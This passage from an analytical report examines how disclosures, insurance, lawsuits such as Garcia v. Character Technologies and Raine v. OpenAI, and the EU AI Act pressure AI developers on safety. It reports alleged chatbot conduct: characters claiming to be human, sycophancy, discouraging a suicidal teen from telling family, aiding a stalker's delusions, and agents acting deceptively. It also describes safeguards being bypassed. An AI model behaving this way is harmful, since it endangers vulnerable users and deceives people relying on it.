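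The index peaked mainly on policy news, such as the passage of the EU AI Act, US executive orders and voluntary commitments by technology companies. Shen interprets these events as making future rules clearer. The exposed shares do well when policy becomes clearer and badly when it is uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them. If Shen is right, investors are pricing uncertainty about regulation rather than penalizing companies whose AI spreads falsehoods, and a safer chatbot would not necessarily reduce a company's exposure to that uncertainty.

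The AI system failures that cause most product incidents produced no index, but they may still cost developers money. A fine or a recall lowers one company's profits, but investors who own many companies can absorb the loss and have no reason to demand a higher return from all of them. An event study is better suited to measuring such losses, provided that the company's shares are publicly traded.

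### Why harm to outsiders rarely reaches the accounts

US companies with publicly traded securities must warn investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies identified AI as a material risk, up from 12 percent in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common concern, at 38 percent.

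Most company warnings about AI risk contain little detail. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) analyzed 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 2.8 percent in 2020 to 41.2 percent in 2025, but only 4.3 percent of the 2025 reports contained anything the paper classed as substantive. Seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed actual harm.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared such warnings with actual AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples of both. For 1,901 incidents, at least one company involved had filed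 both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk.

In half of these incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In another 44.5 percent it disclosed the risk both times, and in 5.2 percent only afterwards. Companies reported 33 of the incidents themselves, or 1.7 percent. They rarely rewrote a warning in response, and only 23 incidents led to a revision that mentioned the product, technology or harm involved.

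Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, which include errors, malfunctions and security flaws, but for 2 percent of harms to social systems, such as disinformation or concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Alphabet's Gemini generated a reply telling a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet warned in its filings of the first kind of harm but not the second.

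The gap appears even within single companies, so differences in care between companies don't fully explain it. Alphabet had disclosed the risk in advance for 66 percent of its system failures and none of its social harms. For Microsoft, the figures were 60 percent and zero. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly reassigned the types of risk among each company's incidents, 29 percent of social harms had a prior warning, compared with 1 percent in the actual data.

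The likely reason is that accounts record what happens to a company's own money. If a fraudster pays $20 for an AI voice service and uses it to steal $20,000 from a pensioner, the developer records $20 of revenue. The theft affects the developer's accounts only if the pensioner can sue, a regulator can impose a fine, or customers leave in protest. Even a lawsuit affects profits only once the company spends money on it or a loss becomes probable enough to record. People harmed by discrimination or a breach of privacy can at least complain and claim compensation, but no particular person has a claim over a polluted information environment.

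Fraud fits this explanation. In 42 percent of fraud incidents, companies never disclosed the type of risk involved, and Allmendinger and colleagues point out that US law largely shields platforms from liability for what third parties post. Their evidence is indirect because they observed disclosures, not costs. Some of the harms that companies didn't disclose may still have cost them money.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, applied a stricter test by looking for specific incidents in the following year's filings. Of 307 incidents at 21 companies, the companies identified four in their filings and mentioned a legal consequence of three more. These disclosures mostly involved large sums or formal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million at Cruise, its driverless car business.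 More severe incidents were no more likely to be disclosed, though seven cases are limited evidence.

An accident also changed Cruise's course. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the next year, citing cost and competition. Because the regulator could take the cars off the road, the accident became expensive much faster than it would have through a loss of reputation.

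Disclosure has improved for the harms that can lead to claims. The share of all matched incidents involving a type of risk the company never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. For social harms, the share fell only from 99 percent before 2024 to 96 percent since. The overall improvement may be mostly nominal, because the researchers counted general statements about a company's AI as disclosure, and almost half of the valid matches they checked depended on one.

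A general warning can still benefit the company. Allmendinger and colleagues report that Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026) found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have lowered the price when they read the warning, in which case an event study of the incident misses part of the cost. Alternatively, companies that issue warnings may differ from those that don't in other ways, such as size. Either way, adding a paragraph to its annual report costs a company far less than making a product safer.

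These records also omit much of the industry. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the filings except Alphabet, but as a private company it had no such filings to compare.

### Insurers exclude more than they price

Insurers could make developers and deployers consider harms that investors ignore, but only if premiums or policy conditions depend on how safe a system is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk from AI agents as largely unpriced. Most of it falls under ordinary cyber, professional and general liability policies written without AI in mind. Insurers call this silent coverage, because the policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes AI failures. A careless company with such a policy may pay the same premium as a careful one.

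Underwriters may also be too optimistic. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, however, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Insurers have begun to respond by excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several other kinds of policy. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, classified 26 insurance products and clauses. Fourteen offered some cover for AI, six were older kinds of policy that left it unclear whether AI was covered, and six were exclusions or expected exclusions.

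A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, so it provides no discount for safety. But it leaves the policyholder to bear the loss, and the policyholder may then buy a safer AI system or delay using AI. About 60 percent of business leaders in a survey cited by Trout and colleagues said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI because of possible errors. Such delays reduce accidents, but they also reduce sales for careful developers.

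The new policies are more selective. Munich Re has insured against declining model performance since 2018. Armilla began selling cover in April 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, and focuses on false output and wider AI liability. The insurer Coalition covers deepfakes. Leung and colleagues relied largely on insurers' public descriptions rather than signed contracts, and they warn that their count of risks covered is an upper limit. A policy advertised as covering hallucinations may have many exceptions in its contract.

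Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, provides the clearest link between safety and insurance. It launched publicly in July 2025 and ties its coverage to an audit of the customer's AI agent. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use safety and performance test scores to set prices, much as cyber insurers use security tests, and give credit for particular safeguards. Insurers have so far priced little of the risk. Policy terms have begun to vary with a deployer's precautions, but there is little sign yet that premiums vary with the safety of the developer whose model the deployer uses.

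Developers have struggled to insure themselves too. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the amount. The reported figure is 1.5 percent of the $20 billion that Trout treated as roughly the limit for one company in his earlier paper.

Insurers are especially wary of failures that start with the developer. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single flaw could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot easily price an AI supplier's mistake that affects many companies. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such failures from coverage for now. If insurers do so, a hospital's premium may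 depend on how well it supervises its chatbot but will not reflect the risk that the underlying model fails everywhere at once.

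## Lawsuits over chatbot harms and what companies changed

A court can make a company pay for harm that never affects its sales or share price. The first well-known ruling about a chatbot's mistake involved Air Canada, which had deployed the chatbot, in a dispute over the price of two plane tickets.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could still claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

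In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customers reasonable care and carelessly gave Moffatt false information, and because Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money.

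Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees, a tiny sum for a company with revenue of about C$21.8 billion in 2023. The complaint probably did more than the order to get the error fixed, because an employee had told Moffatt a year before the ruling that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The ruling mattered more as a warning to other deployers, although the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The ruling also supports the assumption in Tsoy's model that deployers pay when their chatbots mislead customers.

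### What plaintiffs have to prove

Lawsuits against developers over deaths and mental illness are harder to win. US plaintiffs have mostly relied on four legal theories:

- **Defective design.** The company designed the product in a way that made it unreasonably dangerous. Even under strict liability, the plaintiff often has to show that a safer design was feasible.
- **Failure to warn.** The company knew or should have known about a danger and did not tell users or their parents.
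- **Negligence.** The company owed someone reasonable care, failed to take it, and caused harm.
- **Deceptive practices.** The company misled consumers about the product. State attorneys general can usually sue on this ground without an injured person as plaintiff.

Developers can argue, among other defenses, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a chatbot's words. They can also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from claims over content that other people post. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that social media companies have used Section 230 successfully and that AI companies may try it. The law fits chatbots less well because the developer's own model writes the answers.

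Developers can also argue that a chatbot is a service. Strict liability generally applies only to products, so if a court agrees, the plaintiff has to prove carelessness. Even if the plaintiff does, the developer can deny that it owed the victim any duty or that the chatbot caused the harm. Causation is especially hard to prove in suicide cases because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link to anyone else's earlier mistake.

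Design claims are also hard to prove because developers don't program individual chatbot replies. It is difficult to identify which design choice led to a reply, or to show that a different choice would have prevented it. Plaintiffs therefore often focus on features around the model, such as age checks, memory of past conversations, and whether the software ends a dangerous exchange.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

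Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. The defendants were the company behind the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The founders had developed the underlying technology at Google, which later rehired them both, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

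Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*, the company cited many cases in which courts had rejected similar claims against media companies, including claims over a minor's suicide. It also argued that a win for Garcia would violate its users' right to receive speech.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed on May 21, 2025. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they could justify a remedy. Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold yet that the chatbot's output was speech. She also ruled that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas it expressed.

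Conway also allowed the claims of negligence, failure to warn and deceptive practices to proceed. She reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. The deception claim relied partly on characters that insisted they were real people or carried labels such as "Psychologist". She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

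In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman called the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry. He considers words strung together to be speech by definition. He also thinks an app's design can't be separated from its content, because nobody can discuss a defect without discussing the app's replies. That is a fair objection to claims about a flattering personality, but it is weaker against claims about age checks, which a court can assess without reading any replies. Goldman argued that the First Amendment forbids governments to require age checks, but a month later the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites, so any such prohibition has exceptions.

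The part of the ruling about Google may matter most to frontier developers. Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google was liable as a component maker, because Google had contributed the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman worries that any company supplying a language model could then be strictly liable for what others build with it, and might stop letting others build on its models. In the supply-chain models, such a rule would make the provider bear some accident costs directly, rather than only through lower fees as in Tsoy's model.

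Conway refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and a court filing on January 7, 2026, showed that they had agreed to settle. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the dispute, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on products and speech.

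### What Character.AI changed

Character.AI announced suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The resources included a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, the company introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers. It added weekly activity reports for parents in March 2025.

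The largest change came on October 29, 2025, when the company said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 within a month. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters. Until the ban took effect, the company limited their chats to two hours a day.

The timing suggests the lawsuits caused the first changes, at least in part. Character.AI couldn't have built the pop-up in a day, but it chose to announce it on the day of the suit. The cause of the ban is less certain. The ban came five months after Conway's ruling, but only 16 days after California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots and one day after two US senators introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions. The California law did not require a ban. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators.

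These pressures were connected to the lawsuit. Garcia (2025) testified before the US Senate that September and attached court filings from her case. Newspapers covered the suit heavily, and legislators cited the deaths when they proposed new rules. The lawsuit may have contributed to the ban through politics as well as the threat of damages.

Character.AI also gave up relatively little, since minors made up less than 10 percent of its users, according to its chief executive. Still, ending a popular feature for an entire age group goes much further than adding a warning, and it is the clearest case in this litigation of a company withdrawing something its customers wanted.

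### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family discover his plans, and offered to draft a suicide note.

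The Raines brought claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. They say several features of GPT-4o are defects, including its memory of personal details, humanlike expressions of empathy and sycophancy. They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to release GPT-4o one day before a Google event in May 2024. If a court accepted this, the rushed testing would be evidence of negligence.

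ChatGPT's records helped the Raines bring their case. They had their son's conversations, and they say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without stopping the exchanges. Families rarely have such a record when they sue over a death that followed private conversations between two people. Chat logs also make it harder for a developer to claim it could not have known about a danger.

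In an amended complaint that October, the Raines alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on suicide. They said the company had once told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but later told them to keep the conversation going and support the user. This changed the accusation from recklessness to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages. The later rule may have a good reason, because a chatbot that abruptly stops talking can leave a suicidal person alone.

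OpenAI denied responsibility in November. It said that Adam had been suicidal for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use, partly by getting around its safeguards. The family's lawyer objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as designed.

The Raines' case had not reached trial by December 2026. In February, a San Francisco Superior Court judge combined it with 11 others in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Combining cases can save work and prevent conflicting rulings, but it also slowed one of the oldest cases. In the same month, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, 21 months after its release, so any jury verdict on the model will come after its withdrawal.

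### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced or introduced most of its new protections in the months after the suit, when it was also under pressure from state officials, Congress and the press:

| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Other events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| August 4, 2025 | Reminders to take breaks; work on detecting distress | Reports of users with delusions |
| August 26 | Plans for parental controls and better crisis responses | Raine suit; warning from 44 attorneys general the day before |
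| September 2 | 120-day plan; sensitive chats to go to slower reasoning models | Press coverage of the suit |
| September 16 | Plan to estimate users' ages | Senate hearing; federal inquiry announced five days earlier |
| September 29 | Parental controls, including alerts about acute distress | California's bill awaiting signature |
| October 27 | Model retrained to respond better to distress | California law signed two weeks earlier |
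| January 20, 2026 | Age prediction introduced | Character.AI settlement |
| May 7 | Adults can name someone for OpenAI to alert | Coordinated lawsuits continuing |

OpenAI's August 4 announcement, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), shows that some of this work began before the Raines sued. On the day of the suit, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had planned to share more after its next major update but was doing so early because of "recent heartbreaking cases". A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described the work as already underway.

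The changes also resemble what the Raines asked the court to order. The family wanted age verification, parental controls and alerts to parents, and OpenAI introduced parental controls with alerts within five weeks. It later began estimating ages from users' behavior, which is less strict than verifying everyone's age. The Raines also wanted ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm methods automatically and an independent monitor to audit the company every quarter. OpenAI did not announce either measure as part of its plan.

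OpenAI's changes resemble what the lawsuit sought, but this is only moderate evidence that the lawsuit caused them, since parental controls are an obvious remedy that attorneys general and child-safety groups also wanted. The timing is stronger evidence, because OpenAI had offered ChatGPT to teenagers for nearly three years without such controls, then introduced them a month after a family sued over a teenager's death. The lawsuit and the attention it attracted probably led the company to introduce controls that it might otherwise have added later.

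Users also pressed OpenAI to keep GPT-4o. The company removed the model from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5, but many users missed GPT-4o's warmth and protested. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It withdrew the model the following February, when, it said, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. Demand from a small minority had kept GPT-4o available for almost six months after the Raines blamed it for their son's death.

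In October 2025, Sam Altman acknowledged that the restrictions OpenAI had put on ChatGPT because of mental health concerns had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people. He said the company now had new tools to reduce the risk, so it would relax many of the restrictions and allow erotica for verified adults. OpenAI later postponed the erotica. The company did not pause model releases during its 120-day safety plan, and released two updated versions of GPT-5 in that period.

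### Do the safeguards work?

Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reports that the company acknowledged in August 2025 that its protections could weaken during long conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that working with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent.

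The share of satisfactory responses in OpenAI's tests rose from 77 to 91 percent for conversations about suicide and from 50 to 97 percent for emotional dependence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. For psychosis and mania, it rose from 27 to 92 percent, heise online's *ChatGPT* reports. The tests used difficult cases, so the 9 percent failure rate on suicide is not the rate to expect in real conversations. But even a low failure rate could affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people if it had 800 million users.

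Outside clinicians who compared more than 1,800 answers found a smaller improvement, with GPT-5 giving 39 to 52 percent fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. Before the October update, an independent test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate found the opposite. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 53 percent of 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and similar subjects, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the group had used the developers' interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections.

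A *Washington Post* columnist tested the parental controls and got around them in about five minutes by signing out and opening a new account. Age prediction could reduce this problem because it does not depend on a child using the account a parent linked. However, it will sometimes misjudge a user's age, and a determined teenager could find ways to look older besides giving a false name or birth date.

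OpenAI has also tested safety summaries, which are short notes that help ChatGPT recognize danger building up across messages. OpenAI gave the notes an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, but these scores don't measure what happened to the people in the conversations. Users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so OpenAI can add this protection without losing users to a rival. Pressure for safer AI can bring about this kind of improvement most easily.

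It is not yet known whether fewer people come to harm. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls, retrained its model and begun predicting users' ages. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that his family alleges ChatGPT did not end conversations about suicide or alert emergency services. His father said the family had never worried about the technology. Parents who see no danger are unlikely to turn on parental controls, so optional controls may not reach the families who need them.

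A convincing test of whether OpenAI's safeguards save lives would compare rates of self-harm among similar users with and without them. Neither one death nor OpenAI's test scores can settle the question. OpenAI has the conversation records for part of this comparison, but it would need medical data to find out what happened to the users.

### Companies that nobody had sued over a chatbot death

Meta made similar changes without facing a lawsuit of this kind. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within about two weeks, Meta said it was training the chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or romance with teenagers. It announced parental controls that October and suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, three months after Character.AI announced its ban. Copying competitors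 is only one possible reason for these changes, because journalists and senators had also pressed Meta to act, and it was about to stand trial over the effects of its social networks on children.

xAI went the other way. In July 2025, nine months after Garcia sued, it added animated companions to Grok, including a flirtatious character in an app that Apple's store rated as suitable for 12-year-olds. The danger of emotional attachment to chatbots was well known by then, and xAI evidently expected the feature to attract more customers than trouble.

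Crisis messages and parental controls therefore spread beyond the companies that families had sued, but Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat did not become standard. OpenAI continued to let teenagers talk freely to ChatGPT. Many teenagers use ChatGPT for homework, so a ban would have lost OpenAI far more customers than Character.AI lost with its app for talking to fictional characters.

### The lawsuits of 2026

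At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers predicted that the roughly two dozen suits would soon grow to 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. By December, the San Francisco proceeding included 33 suits. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service.

Many of the suits concern suicide or delusions, but others concern medical or legal advice. One plaintiff blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a delay in treatment that ended in a massive blood clot in his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI over legal help ChatGPT gave to a person without a lawyer. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to blame* points out that Nippon treats OpenAI as the provider of a professional service, so calling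 ChatGPT a service may not free the company from liability.

Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot. *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a suit by a woman who says ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. In the economic theory Trout reviewed, liability matters most for outsiders like her.

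The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University claims that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. OpenAI asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss her case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known about the attack in advance and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped it. In October the widow replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. A broad duty to warn would give developers a reason to monitor conversations for violent plans, but they would also read more of what innocent users write and might mistakenly report some of them to the police.

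Courts had mostly ruled on procedure. In April 2026, for example, a federal judge refused to pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had argued that the suit overlapped too much with a state case, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that one case concerns the mother's death and the other the son's. The ruling did not address whether ChatGPT caused either death.

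State governments then joined in. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. Texas sued on October 23 and Oregon in November. The main accusation in the eight coordinated suits is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and rushing out new models without enough safety testing.

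OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with states on policies for all developers. OpenAI could respond to a deception claim by making ChatGPT safer, so that its promises become true, or by promising less. The second option costs less and protects nobody, unless customers notice the weaker promise and go elsewhere. Attorneys general can usually ask for court orders that require particular safeguards, as well as for financial penalties. Such orders would prevent OpenAI from responding only by promising less.

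### What the claims could cost

By early December 2026, no court had ordered a developer to pay damages for a chatbot-related death, and the one large group of settlements is confidential. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court documents do not give the terms. For scale, Google's licensing deal with Character.AI was worth $2.7 billion, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. The secrecy weakens deterrence because other developers cannot tell how much a similar case would cost them.

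The Raines did not name a sum, and Nippon Life seeks about $10.3 million. Verdicts against social media companies give a rough idea of what juries might award. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million to a young woman harmed by the design of their platforms. If all 33 coordinated suits ended in awards of that size, OpenAI would owe about $200 million. That is about 1.5 percent of its 2025 revenue of roughly $13 billion, and it would fit within the $300 million of insurance that the company reportedly arranged. Awards for deaths could be much larger, and more suits are coming.

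Alphabet would earn the same $6 million in about eight minutes, but it would be around 12 percent of annual revenue for Character.AI, which was on course for about $50 million a year at the end of 2025. This difference may help explain why Character.AI made the more drastic change, although its product was also more clearly designed for emotional attachment.

State penalties could be much more expensive, because consumer protection laws often set a maximum for each violation. Arizona's maximum is $10,000 per willful violation. If courts counted each misled user separately, even a small state could claim a very large sum. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about children's safety. If Florida and the eight states that sued on October 14 each won that much from OpenAI, the total would be about $3.4 billion, or a quarter of its 2025 revenue. These scenarios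 are only illustrations, since judges can reduce awards and OpenAI may win or settle.

OpenAI's revenue is also growing quickly and the cases may take years, so a penalty equal to a quarter of one year's sales may be a much smaller share of annual sales by the time the company pays it. A developer deciding whether to release a model this month has to weigh a possible judgment several years away against customers it could lose within weeks. Legal fees, document requests and demands on executives' time are more immediate burdens, but they are small for a company of OpenAI's size.

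### Who can sue

These lawsuits are a poor sample of the harm chatbots do. A lawsuit needs an identifiable victim, a connection to a particular company, and someone willing to spend years on it. The death of a teenager who left saved conversations meets these conditions, but the gradual loss of friends because a flattering chatbot is easier to be with probably does not, even if that happens to far more people.

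The number of lawsuits against each company does not show whose products are safer. OpenAI has the most cases, but it also has the most users. In their request to combine the cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers cited a March 2025 report that about 72 percent of people who used chatbots had used ChatGPT. A less popular chatbot could be several times as dangerous per user and still lead to fewer lawsuits. Publicity also affects the count, since a family may connect a death with a chatbot only after reading about someone else's case.

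This selection affects what companies fix. The changes at Character.AI and OpenAI focused on teenagers and people in crisis, who appear in most of the early complaints. Companies had less legal reason to reduce the ordinary sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues measured, because no single agreeable answer causes an injury that a court can put a dollar amount on.

The state suits cover a somewhat wider range of harms, since an attorney general can sue on behalf of the public. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states mention damage to critical thinking, which would be hard for an individual to sue over. The states also warn of AI agents that commit computer crimes or act deceptively, citing OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa made OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents a separate claim. These concerns about agents are the closest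 this litigation has come to addressing the loss of human control over AI, and the states raised them only after OpenAI had acknowledged the incident.

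## The EU AI Act in force

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. It requires precautions against harm that hasn't happened yet, whereas a plaintiff can sue only after being injured. The Act applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever it is based.

### What model developers have to do

The Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict conditions for others that it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Under the Act, a developer that puts such a model on the market is its provider.

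According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the material used in training. The documentation could also strengthen market pressure. Deployers in Tsoy's model pay more for a safer AI model, but real deployers can do so only if they know which AI model is safer.

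The Act also covers systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists the four extra duties for providers of these models: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The risks include catastrophic ones that the chatbot lawsuits barely addressed, such as loss of human control, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons.

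The Commission classifies models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Training computation is easier to measure than danger but predicts it imperfectly, since a smaller model might still be very good at hacking. The Commission is reviewing the threshold. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel consists of 60 independent experts and can issue an alert by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

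Most of these duties concern safety practices, but a few of the Act's other rules govern behavior directly. Since August 2026, for example, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The Character.AI characters that insisted they were real people would probably have broken this rule.

Providers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so in this respect the Act is much weaker than the aviation rules Hendrycks admired.

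### The Code of Practice

A duty to "mitigate systemic risk" is open to many interpretations, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that breaks the duties into tasks. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) gives May 2 as the planned publication date, but the Code appeared more than two months later, on July 10, 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

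A company that signs the safety chapter has to write a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards they trigger. For each model, it then:

1. identifies the systemic risks, always including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
2. tests the model for them, normally with the help of qualified outside evaluators;
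3. compares the results with the level of risk it has said it will accept, and adds safeguards if the model exceeds that level;
4. sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report on the model, normally by the day of release.

After releasing a model, the company has to watch for serious incidents and report them. It has two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious damage to someone's health.

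The Code makes it easier to see whether a company has done its safety work. But each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk, so two developers could follow the same steps and one could release a much more dangerous model than the other.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". TechInformed reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach", and that no Chinese company was on the first list.

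Companies that refused to sign the code of practice remain bound by the Act, but they must show in some other way that they comply. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signers could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

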